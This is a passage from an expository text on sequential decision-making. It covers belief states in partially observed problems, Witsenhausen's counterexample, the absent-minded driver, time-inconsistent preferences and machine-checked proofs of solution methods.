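The best action can depend on the running total. Suppose that in the stochastic climate example the target is 7, the world is in Good, and one step is left. With 6 received so far, the decision maker should choose Low, which reaches the target for certain, while High may leave a shortfall of 1. With 3 received, Low gives a total of 6 and a certain shortfall of 1. High is then the better choice because it reaches 7 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves a shortfall of 4, for an expected shortfall of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

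Including the running total makes the state space larger. The increase is manageable in the climate example, where all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so there are at most 41 possible totals after ten steps. With less regular rewards, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Researchers therefore usually treat the running total as a continuous quantity, which a computer can handle only approximately. Godbout and Durand note that the total also has no natural bounds, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

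They list as a further disadvantage that the method finds the best policy for only one initial risk level α. Whether it has this limitation depends on the setup. The smallest expected shortfall for a given target z does not depend on α, so if the state records the remaining gap between the target and the running total, a single table covering all gaps serves every risk level, with only z to choose again for each α.

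## Optimal given what is known at each step

A policy can use only what the decision maker observes. A proof of optimality therefore shows only that a policy sequence is at least as good as any other that uses the same information, and someone who knows more may do better.

If the decision maker at the last step of the stochastic climate example could not tell whether the world was in Good or Bad and considered both equally likely, Low would be optimal. Its expected reward is 3 in Good and 1.2 in Bad, or 2.1 on average, while High's is 3.2 in Good and 0 in Bad, or 1.6 on average. If the world was in Good and would have stayed there, High would have yielded a reward of 4 instead of 3. Low was then the wrong choice in hindsight, but it was still optimal because no rule available to the decision maker picks High only in such cases.

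### The value of information

The **value of information** is how much an additional observation raises the best achievable score. If the decision maker could see the state, the best rule would be to choose High in Good and Low in Bad, with an expected reward of 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.2. Seeing the state is therefore worth 0.1. Someone who also knew when High was about to move the world into Bad could avoid High in those cases and would earn 2.5 on average. People who judge a decision by its outcome apply this last standard, although no observation can reveal a chance event before it happens.

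For a single decision maker who remembers the past, the value of information is never negative, because the decision maker can always ignore an observation. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out that information can have negative value when there are several players.

Berker and colleagues measure the value of information as the ratio of the expected payoff with it to the expected payoff without it, and look for the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. In one of their examples, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon. If the buyer's payoff is 1 for buying a good car or declining a lemon, and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.5 without an inspection and 1 with one, so the ratio is 2. In the climate example the ratio is only 2.2/2.1, but with other payoffs it could also reach 2. Knowing the largest ratio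 helps when someone has to decide who gets which information before the payoffs are settled. Berker and colleagues prove that for perfect information the largest ratio is always a whole number if the decision maker forgets nothing. Deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Observations are often unreliable. Suppose the state is hidden, but a sensor reports it correctly 80% of the time. The decision maker can use a reading by applying **Bayes' rule**, which multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then divides each product by the sum of the products. If Good and Bad each have a prior probability of 0.5 and the reading is Good, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Good and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Bad, so the probability of Good is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

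The resulting probability distribution over hidden states is called the **belief state**, or belief. If b is the probability of Good, Low is worth 3b + 1.2(1 − b) = 1.2 + 1.8b and High is worth 3.2b. High is better when b is above 6/7, or about 0.857.

| Readings so far | Probability of Good | Low | High | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | Low |
| Good | 0.8 | 2.64 | 2.56 | Low |
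| Good, Good | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 | 2.89 | 3.01 | High |

The last row assumes that the two readings err independently.

A single reading is worth nothing here, because Low is best whatever the sensor reports. Two readings are worth 0.04, because both come out Good with probability 0.34, and High is then better than Low by about 0.12. If each reading cost 0.01, someone who considered only the next reading would never buy the first. Backward induction avoids this mistake by starting with the second reading, which is worth 0.08 if the first was Good and nothing if the first was Bad. The first reading is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.01) = 0.035, which is more than it costs.

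When actions change the hidden state, the decision maker first predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with the new observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over s, O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rewards count as observations if the decision maker sees them. In the climate example they would reveal the next state completely, since Low pays 3 only if the world reaches Good.

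The belief contains everything relevant from the past, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for all later states, rewards and observations, whatever actions follow. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation. One can therefore treat the belief as the state of an ordinary stochastic problem, a result that *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits to Åström (1965). A record of all past observations would also work, but as *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes, it grows with every step, while the belief always has one probability per hidden state. The latest reading alone is not enough. After two readings, someone who used only the second would always choose Low and earn 2.1 on average, instead of 2.14.

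The optimality equation becomes

vₖ(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) vₖ₋₁(b′) ],

where ρ(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over o, and b′ is the belief after a and o. The proof of Bellman's principle applies as before, and the resulting policies are optimal from every belief at once.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program cannot go through them one by one. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) summarises Smallwood and Sondik's (1973) result that, with finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, the value function for a fixed horizon is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. A program therefore only has to store the linear pieces. In the example with one step left, the value is the larger of 1.2 + 1.8b and 3.2b. With more steps, each piece gives the value of one conditional plan,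 which consists of an action for now and a further plan for each possible observation.

The convexity of the value function also explains why an observation cannot lower the optimal value on average. The possible beliefs after an observation average to the belief before it, and a convex function's average over those beliefs is at least its value at the earlier belief.

### What partial observation costs

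With two actions and two possible readings, the number of conditional plans grows from 2 for one step to 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. If the state were visible, backward induction would need only 20 evaluations for five steps. Programs reduce the number of plans by discarding those that are not best at any belief, though many can remain. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) describes how they do this with linear programming.

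No method is likely to remove this difficulty in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving problems with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of hidden states. Such problems are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, which includes all the problems in NP. For problems that never end, Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some policy scores above a given threshold, even when later rewards are discounted.

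With a discount factor below 1, however, a program can approximate the best value arbitrarily closely. The two facts are compatible because the program may narrow the range forever without determining which side of the threshold the best value is on. As with a visible state, the change between successive value functions gives a bound on the error. Solvers such as HSVI and SARSOP maintain a lower bound, which is the value of a policy they have found, and an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. One simple upper bound is the best value achievable when the state is visible. In the example without a sensor, the two bounds are 2.1 and 2.2, so one knows without solving the problem exactly that no policy can beat Low by more than 0.1.

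Another approach replaces the belief with a small memory that only partly summarises past observations. The best policy with such a memory is optimal only among policies with the same memory limit.

### When deciders share a goal but not their information

Suppose two people each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. They both receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. A joint plan is **person-by-person optimal** if nobody can improve the common score by changing only their own rule. The plan in which both choose B meets this condition, because a change by one person lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the joint optimum is for both to choose A.

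Backward induction avoided a similar problem earlier by evaluating the second choice separately in each state the first could lead to. That is impossible here because the second person does not know whether the first chose A or B. The second person must therefore make the same choice in both cases, and which choice is better depends on the first person's rule. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an equivalent example in which one person makes both moves but forgets the first before making the second.

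In 1968, Witsenhausen published a problem of this kind that looks simple but turned out to be very hard. A first controller observes a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and may change it to x₁ for a penalty of k²(x₁ − x)². A second controller observes x₁ with added noise of standard deviation 1 and estimates it, for a penalty equal to the squared error. The shared goal is to minimize the expected total penalty. If the second controller also observed x, the first could leave the number unchanged and the second could estimate it exactly, so the total penalty would be zero.

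*Joint Communication and Control* (2024) recalls that the best rule is linear when one controller sees the complete state in a problem of this type. Here, nonlinear rules can do better. With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the moves have an average cost of about 0.40. They also signal to the second controller which point was chosen, and it almost always guesses correctly because the two points are ten standard deviations of the noise apart.

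The best linear pair is nevertheless person-by-person optimal. If one controller uses a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear, so the controllers must change both rules together to reduce the cost to 0.40.

Backward induction cannot solve the last step first, because the best guess of x₁ depends on how likely each value is given the noisy reading. That likelihood depends on the first controller's rule, which has not been chosen yet. A single decision maker with a hidden state does not have this problem, because its belief about the state depends on its past actions, which it remembers, and not on the rule that chose them.

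The search for the best pair is also non-convex, so a method that improves the rules gradually may stop at a pair that is not the best. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) derive two linked equations that a person-by-person optimal pair satisfies. Their numerical solutions agree with Witsenhausen's observation that linear rules are best for some values of σ and k and not for others. A preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026), claims to locate the boundary between the two cases exactly. It also claims that, where linear rules are not best, no formula built from finitely many arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms and case distinctions gives an optimal first rule.

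It is easier to prove that a rule is within a constant factor of optimal than to prove that it is optimal. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied two variants with bounded disturbances. They showed that rules which move x to one of several separate points can outperform linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor and always perform within a constant factor of the optimum.

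### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can cause even more trouble when a decision maker does not notice that the same situation has come up before. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second, and 1 for driving past both. The driver cannot tell the two intersections apart or remember having passed one.

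Any plan must therefore treat both intersections alike. If the driver continues with probability p at each, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average. Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so randomising helps here. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with proving that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision maker may face the same choice twice without noticing. A driver who recognised the intersections would earn 4, so being able to tell them apart is worth 4 − 4/3 = 8/3.

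Backward induction does not work here because it requires fixing the policy at the second intersection before choosing one at the first, and the same rule applies at both. A belief about the current location does not help, because that belief depends on p.

The dispute is about what the driver should do on reaching an intersection. Under the best plan, the driver always comes to the first intersection and comes to the second on 2/3 of trips. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the driver should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver now considers a new p for the rest of the trip, its expected payoff is

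0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is 1.6 for p = 2/3 but reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, so the driver seems to have a reason to exit more often than planned. Yet the driver was certain to reach an intersection and so learns nothing by arriving at one. Unlike in more familiar cases of abandoned plans, the driver's preferences have not changed either. The revision also does worse than the original plan if the driver uses it at both intersections, since p = 1/3 then earns only 1. Such a review would leave p unchanged only at 4/9, which earns about 1.19.

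Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver controls only the action at the present intersection and must take behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Then the two actions compare as follows:

- Exiting now pays 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
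- Continuing now is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. A companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, states more generally that a decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. The converse is false, because in the game with A and B, choosing B twice is optimal at the action stage but not at the planning stage. The result also depends on the model of the driver's knowledge. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs a counterexample using variants in which the driver's information no longer divides the intersections into separate groups. In these variants, more information can make the driver worse off.

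The reply did not persuade Piccione and Rubinstein. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may face identical circumstances again. They also think the puzzle is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. The best plan is then to continue, but a driver who follows it is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting appears to be worth 2 instead of 1. The test proposed by Aumann and colleagues does not help in this case, because neither fixed plan passes it. Piccione and Rubinstein still do not recommend revising the plan, and in their original paper they call commitment to the best initial plan the normative rule.

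Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* questions why the driver needs a second test. At each intersection, the driver could recompute the best initial plan and follow it without estimating where the car is. This objection is sound if the aim is to maximize average earnings per trip, but it does not settle what the driver should believe while driving.

Part of the confusion comes from double counting. If the driver assumes that the p chosen now applies at both intersections, and weights each intersection by how often the car gets there, the expected payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and the best p is about 0.53. This calculation counts the payoff twice for every trip that reaches the second intersection, although the driver receives it only once.

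*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways of reasoning that avoid the error. The driver can weight intersections by visits and hold behaviour at the other intersection fixed, as Aumann and colleagues propose, or count each trip once and let the choice apply at both intersections, which gives 4p − 3p² again. Both methods always accept a best initial plan, but they can also accept worse ones.

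Finding the best initial plan can be hard. A plan's expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, like 4p − 3p² for the driver, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes how to turn such polynomial maximisation problems into decision problems for someone who forgets. A decision maker with perfect memory can find an optimal plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that for a decision maker who forgets, it is NP-hard even to determine whether any plan reaches a given expected payoff. This remains true when the decision maker takes at most three actions in a row and cannot tell any decision points apart.

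## When the best plan and the best step disagree

The proofs so far assume the same ranking of outcomes at every step. They also assume that the next state depends on the present state, the action and perhaps chance, but not on what other people expect the decision maker to do later. Line 2 of the proof of Bellman's principle uses both assumptions, because it replaces a rival sequence's later policies with the best ones and changes nothing else. If tomorrow's ranking differs from today's, the later policies that are best by tomorrow's ranking may not be best by today's. If other people anticipate the later policies, replacing those policies also changes the state they start from.

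Either way, the best plan can contain an action that is no longer best when the time comes to take it. Such a plan is **time-inconsistent**. The decision makers in this section forget nothing, unlike the absent-minded driver.

### Preferences that change with the date

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who are free to reconsider their best plan will generally not keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected.

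Suppose a chooser values a reward in full on the day it arrives and at half on any earlier day. The chooser can have 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today these are worth 3 and 5, so the best plan is to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be worth 6 and the 10 will still be worth 5, so the chooser will take the 6.

Now suppose the chooser can also take 4 today and give up the later choice. The result depends on whether the chooser foresees the change of mind and can prevent it:

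| Chooser | Belief about tomorrow | Actions | Worth by today's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | "I will wait for the 10" | refuses the 4, then takes the 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | "I will take the 6" | takes the 4 | 4 |
| Committed | "I cannot take the 6" | refuses the 4, then waits for the 10 | 5 |

Only the committed chooser's policy sequence is optimal by today's ranking. Each of the sophisticated chooser's actions is best by that day's ranking, given what the chooser will do later. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which he describes as finding the best plan among those one will actually follow. Each day, the naive chooser takes the first step of a plan that is optimal by that day's ranking but never finishes the plan, so the steps together may be bad by every day's ranking.

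Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an extreme example. A decision maker can collect a reward once, and it is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The decision maker cares only about the present step and the next, so waiting one more step always looks better. A naive decision maker waits forever and receives nothing, although each two-step plan is provably optimal for its two steps. Game-playing programs similarly often look ahead a fixed number of moves. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in games, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing like this.

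A sophisticated chooser in the first example would give up as much as 1 today to be able to commit, because commitment raises the value of the outcome from 4 to 5. Strotz saw the same trade in savings clubs with low returns, and in his own decision to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from committing more often, and that they will also give something up to keep their options open.

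Whether commitment is an improvement depends on whose ranking counts. Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and doubted that one can say what such a person really wants. His practical suggestion was to trust the decisions people make well in advance, such as how much to save starting a couple of years from now.

### Successive selves as players in a game

Backward induction can find the sophisticated chooser's plan if the modeller treats the chooser on each day as a separate player, or "self", with its own ranking. Tomorrow's self would choose the 6. Today's self takes that choice as given and compares 4 with 3. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no self can gain by changing its own action, even in states that the plan never reaches.

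Yet every self would prefer waiting for the 10 to taking the 4 today. Today's self values the 10 at 5, which is more than 4. If the selves count only present and later rewards, taking the 4 leaves the later selves with 0, while waiting is worth 5 to tomorrow's self and 10 to the last. They cannot get the 10 without commitment, because tomorrow's self would take the 6 if today's self refused the 4. Lattimore and Hutter give another example, with two selves, in which the equilibrium is worth 8 to the first and 0 to the second, although a different plan would be worth 9 and 6.

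There can also be several equilibria. In the example with the growing reward, one equilibrium is to collect at odd-numbered steps and wait at even-numbered ones. A self at an odd step has no reason to wait, because the next self would wait too and it does not care about what comes after that. Collecting only at even steps is an equilibrium for the same reason. The first self gets 1/2 from the first equilibrium and 2/3 from the second. Lattimore and Hutter expect the first self to choose the better one, but they consider the lack of a unique answer a further reason to avoid inconsistent preferences.

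### The one-step deviation principle

The sophisticated plan passes a test that was enough to prove optimality in earlier sections: no change to a single policy raises the value from any state. This test is the **one-step deviation principle**, and it proves optimality only under four conditions:

- The same ranking applies at every step.
- The test covers every state, including those the original sequence never enters.
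- The transition function and the way of combining rewards satisfy the assumptions of the earlier proofs.
- There is a last step, or rewards far in the future make a negligible difference.

The sophisticated plan violates the condition about rankings. Refusing the 4 and waiting for the 10 would be better by today's ranking. The test does not detect this because it evaluates tomorrow's choice by tomorrow's ranking, which puts the 6 first.

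An interest-free debt shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a debtor owes 1 and at each step can either pay or wait, with no penalty or deadline. Paying at once passes the test in every state, because waiting one step and then paying also costs 1. Never paying costs nothing, but the test misses this plan because it can't be reached by changing a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step would lower the cost to 0.9, so the test would show that paying at once isn't optimal. The principle holds for problems that never end if rewards are bounded and the discount factor is a constant below 1.

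### Which discounting keeps plans consistent

Strotz showed that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, plans stay consistent only under a constant discount factor. Suppose that in 1956 someone plans how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 the person will keep to the plan if the relative weight of the two years has not changed. The weights for delays of one and two years must therefore have the same ratio as those for no delay and one year. The same argument for later years shows that each further year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor.

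Lattimore and Hutter also allow the weights to depend on the decision maker's age. They prove that plans are consistent in every problem exactly when, at each later step, the weights on the remaining rewards are proportional to the original weights on those rewards. Proportional weights multiply all values by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the relative weight of two dates changes, the ranking reverses for some pair of rewards, one at each date.

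| Weight of a reward | Consistent? |
|---|---|
| γ to the power of the delay | yes |
| full weight up to a fixed date, none afterwards | yes |
| a fixed weight for each calendar date | yes |
| full weight for the present step and the next, none afterwards | no |
| full weight today, half weight later | no |
| 1/(1 + delay) | no |

A calendar date may have a large fixed weight because it is a birthday. This weight causes no inconsistency because it does not change as the birthday approaches.

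The last row is an example of hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. If an amount due in d days is weighted by 1/(1 + d), the $110 is initially worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55.

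Small inconsistencies in how an agent discounts future rewards do little harm. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter add up the differences between the discount weights used at successive steps to bound how much the agent can lose, measured by its initial weights, when it later changes its plan. Rounding errors in a constant discount factor therefore cannot cause the endless waiting in their example.

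### When other people anticipate the policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan can be inconsistent even if everyone agrees on one unchanging objective. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) calls the result surprising because it does not require a greedy ruler or conflicting goals.

In their main example, unemployment falls below its usual rate when inflation is higher than people expected, and rises above it when inflation is lower. Let x be inflation and e expected inflation, both in percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is u = 5 + e − x and the loss to society is x² + 4u. The government chooses x after people have formed their expectations.

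| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |

The government does best to choose 2% inflation whatever people expect, because x² − 4x is smallest at x = 2. People who understand this expect 2%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the cost is 24. A binding rule of zero inflation would lower the cost to 20 with the same unemployment. A mere promise of zero inflation does not work, because if people believed it, the government could lower the cost to 16 by breaking it.

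Backward induction goes wrong here because it treats expected inflation as part of a state that policy cannot affect. Given that state, 2% is the correct choice. But the policy determines which state the government faces, and changing the policy from 0% to 2% moves the government from the first pair of rows to the second. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government is not shortsighted. It considers all future effects of its action, but not the earlier effect of people knowing that it would act this way.

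"Rules Rather than Discretion" also gives examples that don't depend on economic forecasts. A government may want no houses in a flood plain, but once people have built there, its best action is to build dams to protect them. People who know this build the houses. Similarly, once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it, but inventors who expect to lose their patents may not invent anything.

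The result depends on how people form expectations. If they expected last year's inflation to continue, expected inflation would be an ordinary part of the state, and backward induction would be appropriate. Kydland and Prescott assumed instead that people's forecasts are right on average. They acknowledged that this assumption was debatable, but argued that backward induction fails even if people can only partly predict policy.

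A modeller can represent the better solution by making the choice of a binding rule the first action. People's expectations then follow from the rule, and comparing 20 with 24 is straightforward. This approach only helps a government that can bind itself. The rule may also prescribe different actions for different circumstances, but whoever writes it has to foresee those circumstances.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

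Backward induction can also lead to a poor result for both players in a game. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. A round gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 and the other receives 0.

In round ten, the last round, defecting gives a player more whatever the other player does. Both players therefore expect defection in round ten regardless of what happens in round nine, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If both players reason this way, they defect throughout and receive 10 each, although cooperating throughout would give them 30 each.

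Against some opponents, the best policy sequence includes cooperation. Suppose a player knows that the other will cooperate until someone defects and will defect from then on. The player then faces an ordinary sequential decision problem in which the state records whether anyone has defected. Backward induction gives cooperation for nine rounds and defection in the last, for a total of 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting in round nine as well would give only 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. The result of 10 each requires both players to know the number of rounds and to expect each other to use backward induction at every point.

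### Must a rational plan stand up at every step?

The way a person ranks risks can also make their plans inconsistent. Shefrin (2025) describes people who plan to accept a risk tomorrow but change their minds as events unfold. Ranking risks by a score such as CVaR can also cause this inconsistency.

For example, suppose someone prefers 3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000, but prefers a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. They enter a draw that leaves them with nothing with probability 0.75 and otherwise lets them choose between 3,000 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives them a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of 4,000, which they prefer to the 0.25 chance of 3,000 they would get by planning to take the 3,000. Once they reach the choice, however, they prefer the certain 3,000.

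*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) rejects such preferences. Hammond requires choices in a decision tree to be consistent with choices in the parts of it that remain later, and to depend only on the available consequences, not on the tree's structure. Choosing before or after the draw should therefore make no difference. These requirements imply the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third possibility does not change their ranking. If choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, they must maximise expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot have the preferences in the example because, if getting nothing has utility 0, multiplying both options' chances by 0.25 also multiplies their expected utilities by 0.25, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

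For Hammond, an optimal policy sequence maximises expected utility and remains optimal at each later step, judged only by what can still happen. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he links rationality to avoiding consequences one could have predicted regretting.

McClennen disagrees in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and later work. In his view, a rational person can be **resolute**, adopting the best plan and keeping to it even if another action later seems better. A resolute person who wins the draw still takes the gamble. A sophisticated person with the same preferences would foresee taking the 3,000 and so end up with the plan that looked worse before the draw. For McClennen, an optimal policy sequence is therefore one that is best at the start and that the person can rationally carry out because they adopted it.

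Resolute choice is most controversial when following the plan no longer brings any benefit by the time one has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who at midnight intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink, and someone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the person overall, and conclude that drinking is rational. Many philosophers find this conclusion implausible.

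They are more willing to accept that a person should resist temptation. In Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, someone receives $10,000 for each tiny, irreversible increase in an electric current. No single increase is noticeable, but after a thousand the pain is excruciating. Bratman argues that a rational person would choose a stopping point and keep to it, because abandoning the plan whenever one more increase looks attractive leads to regret. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the person needs no plan as long as they stop in good time. The self-torturer also prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first to the last. These cyclic preferences are not a total preorder, so the earlier proofs do not apply to them even if they never change.

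Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offers a different defence of people who do not maximise expected utility. He rejects the assumption that risks a person has already run become irrelevant once they are over. Someone who has won the draw also ran a 0.75 risk of getting nothing, and may judge the remaining options as parts of that whole gamble. Such a person still prefers the 0.8 chance of 4,000, so needs no resolve to take it. For Machina, a policy sequence that is optimal at the start stays optimal at each later step, provided that the later rankings take past risks into account.

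A program for Machina's chooser would have to record those risks in the state, including outcomes that did not occur. If it scored only what could still happen after the draw, it would choose the certain 3,000.

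## Machine-checked proofs, approximate computation and errors in the model

A proof that backward induction is correct does not show that a particular program carries it out correctly. The program may contain a mistake or round its numbers, and the modeller may give it a wrong transition function. Researchers can rule out many programming mistakes by having a computer check a proof that the program is correct. Rounding and a wrong transition function can still cause losses, but researchers can often bound those losses.

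### What a proof assistant checks

A **proof assistant** is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user states the definitions, the theorem and the main steps of the proof, and the assistant fills in the details down to the axioms. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, every inference must pass through a small component called the **kernel**. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, who used Isabelle/HOL to verify several solution methods, explain that a bug in the tools around the kernel can cause an error message but not an invalid proof.

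Botta and colleagues wrote their 2017 framework in Idris, a programming language in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a value of that type. A proof that a policy sequence is optimal is a function that takes any rival sequence and any state and returns evidence that the rival's value is no higher. Because the program and its proof are in the same language, a change to the program that breaks the proof stops the program from compiling. Users who supply their own states, actions, transition function and rewards get both a program and a proof for their problem. Those who write a faster program can test its answers against those of the verified program.

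Formal checking has also exposed gaps in published proofs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz worked from Puterman's standard textbook, which covers a variant of value iteration that uses each new state value as soon as it is computed instead of waiting for the next round. The textbook proof assumed without argument that one policy attains the maximum in all states. They supplied the argument, and they also had to change how the algorithm picks its final policy before they could prove that policy nearly optimal.

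### What it takes on trust

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. Users can add axioms, which Idris calls postulates. In an introductory example, *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2017) postulates that grouping does not matter when multiplying the computer's standard decimal numbers, so that (x × y) × z = x × (y × z). This is false when x and y are 10²⁰⁰ and z is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The left side is infinite because x × y exceeds the largest number the format can hold, while the right side is about 10²⁰⁰. The postulate only illustrates the notation there, but in general a false axiom can make false theorems provable.

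*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a machine-learning paper with proofs in the proof assistant Lean, takes some standard results as axioms because Lean's library did not contain them in a usable form. It lists them all, so readers know what they would have to check elsewhere.

A proof about an algorithm also has to apply to the program that runs. Isabelle/HOL can translate verified definitions into an ordinary programming language, but the user then has to trust the translator, the compiler and any code added by hand. In Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's solver, an unverified program reads the problem file. If that program misread a probability, the solver's guarantee would apply to a different problem from the one in the file.

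The gap can be wider when the program is a neural network. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TORCHLEAN* that people often verify an exported copy of a network, which may not compute the same thing as the network in use. Their Lean framework gives the analysis and the running program a common definition, but it does not verify fast code for graphics processors, which it treats as an outside component.

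A further difficulty is that most proofs are about real numbers, while most programs use floating-point numbers, which round after nearly every operation. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's solver avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but these become longer with every step of value iteration. With γ = 19/20, for example, the denominators can grow twentyfold at each step. Their floating-point version is faster but has no formal guarantee. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) later provided a formal guarantee for a floating-point version of interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound on each value. Always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up keeps the exact value between them. The proof extends down to low-level code, and the paper reports speeds comparable to those of leading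 unverified tools.

A proof assistant cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one the user had in mind. The Idris proof of 2017 was correct, but it concerned the stepwise score V, which for some measures differs from the score of the whole. The definitions also need checking. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) defines the value of a policy in a problem that never ends as the sum of the expected discounted rewards of all steps. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz start from the total reward along each whole course of events, which is closer to what a decision maker cares about, and prove that the two definitions agree.

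Language models have made formal proofs easier to write, but someone still has to check that the theorem means what was intended. With the help of language models, Zhang learned Lean and completed a large proof in three months of part-time work (*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, 2025). In November 2025, Zhang considered the models good at proving statements already in formal language, but not yet reliable at translating theorems into it. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) describes about 3,700 lines of Lean, most of which the author developed with the model Claude Opus 4.7, guiding and reviewing its work. A referee can recheck the proofs with Lean's kernel without reading them. A table in the paper matches its results to the Lean theorems, but a reader has to judge whether each pair means the same thing.

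### Which programs the theorems cover

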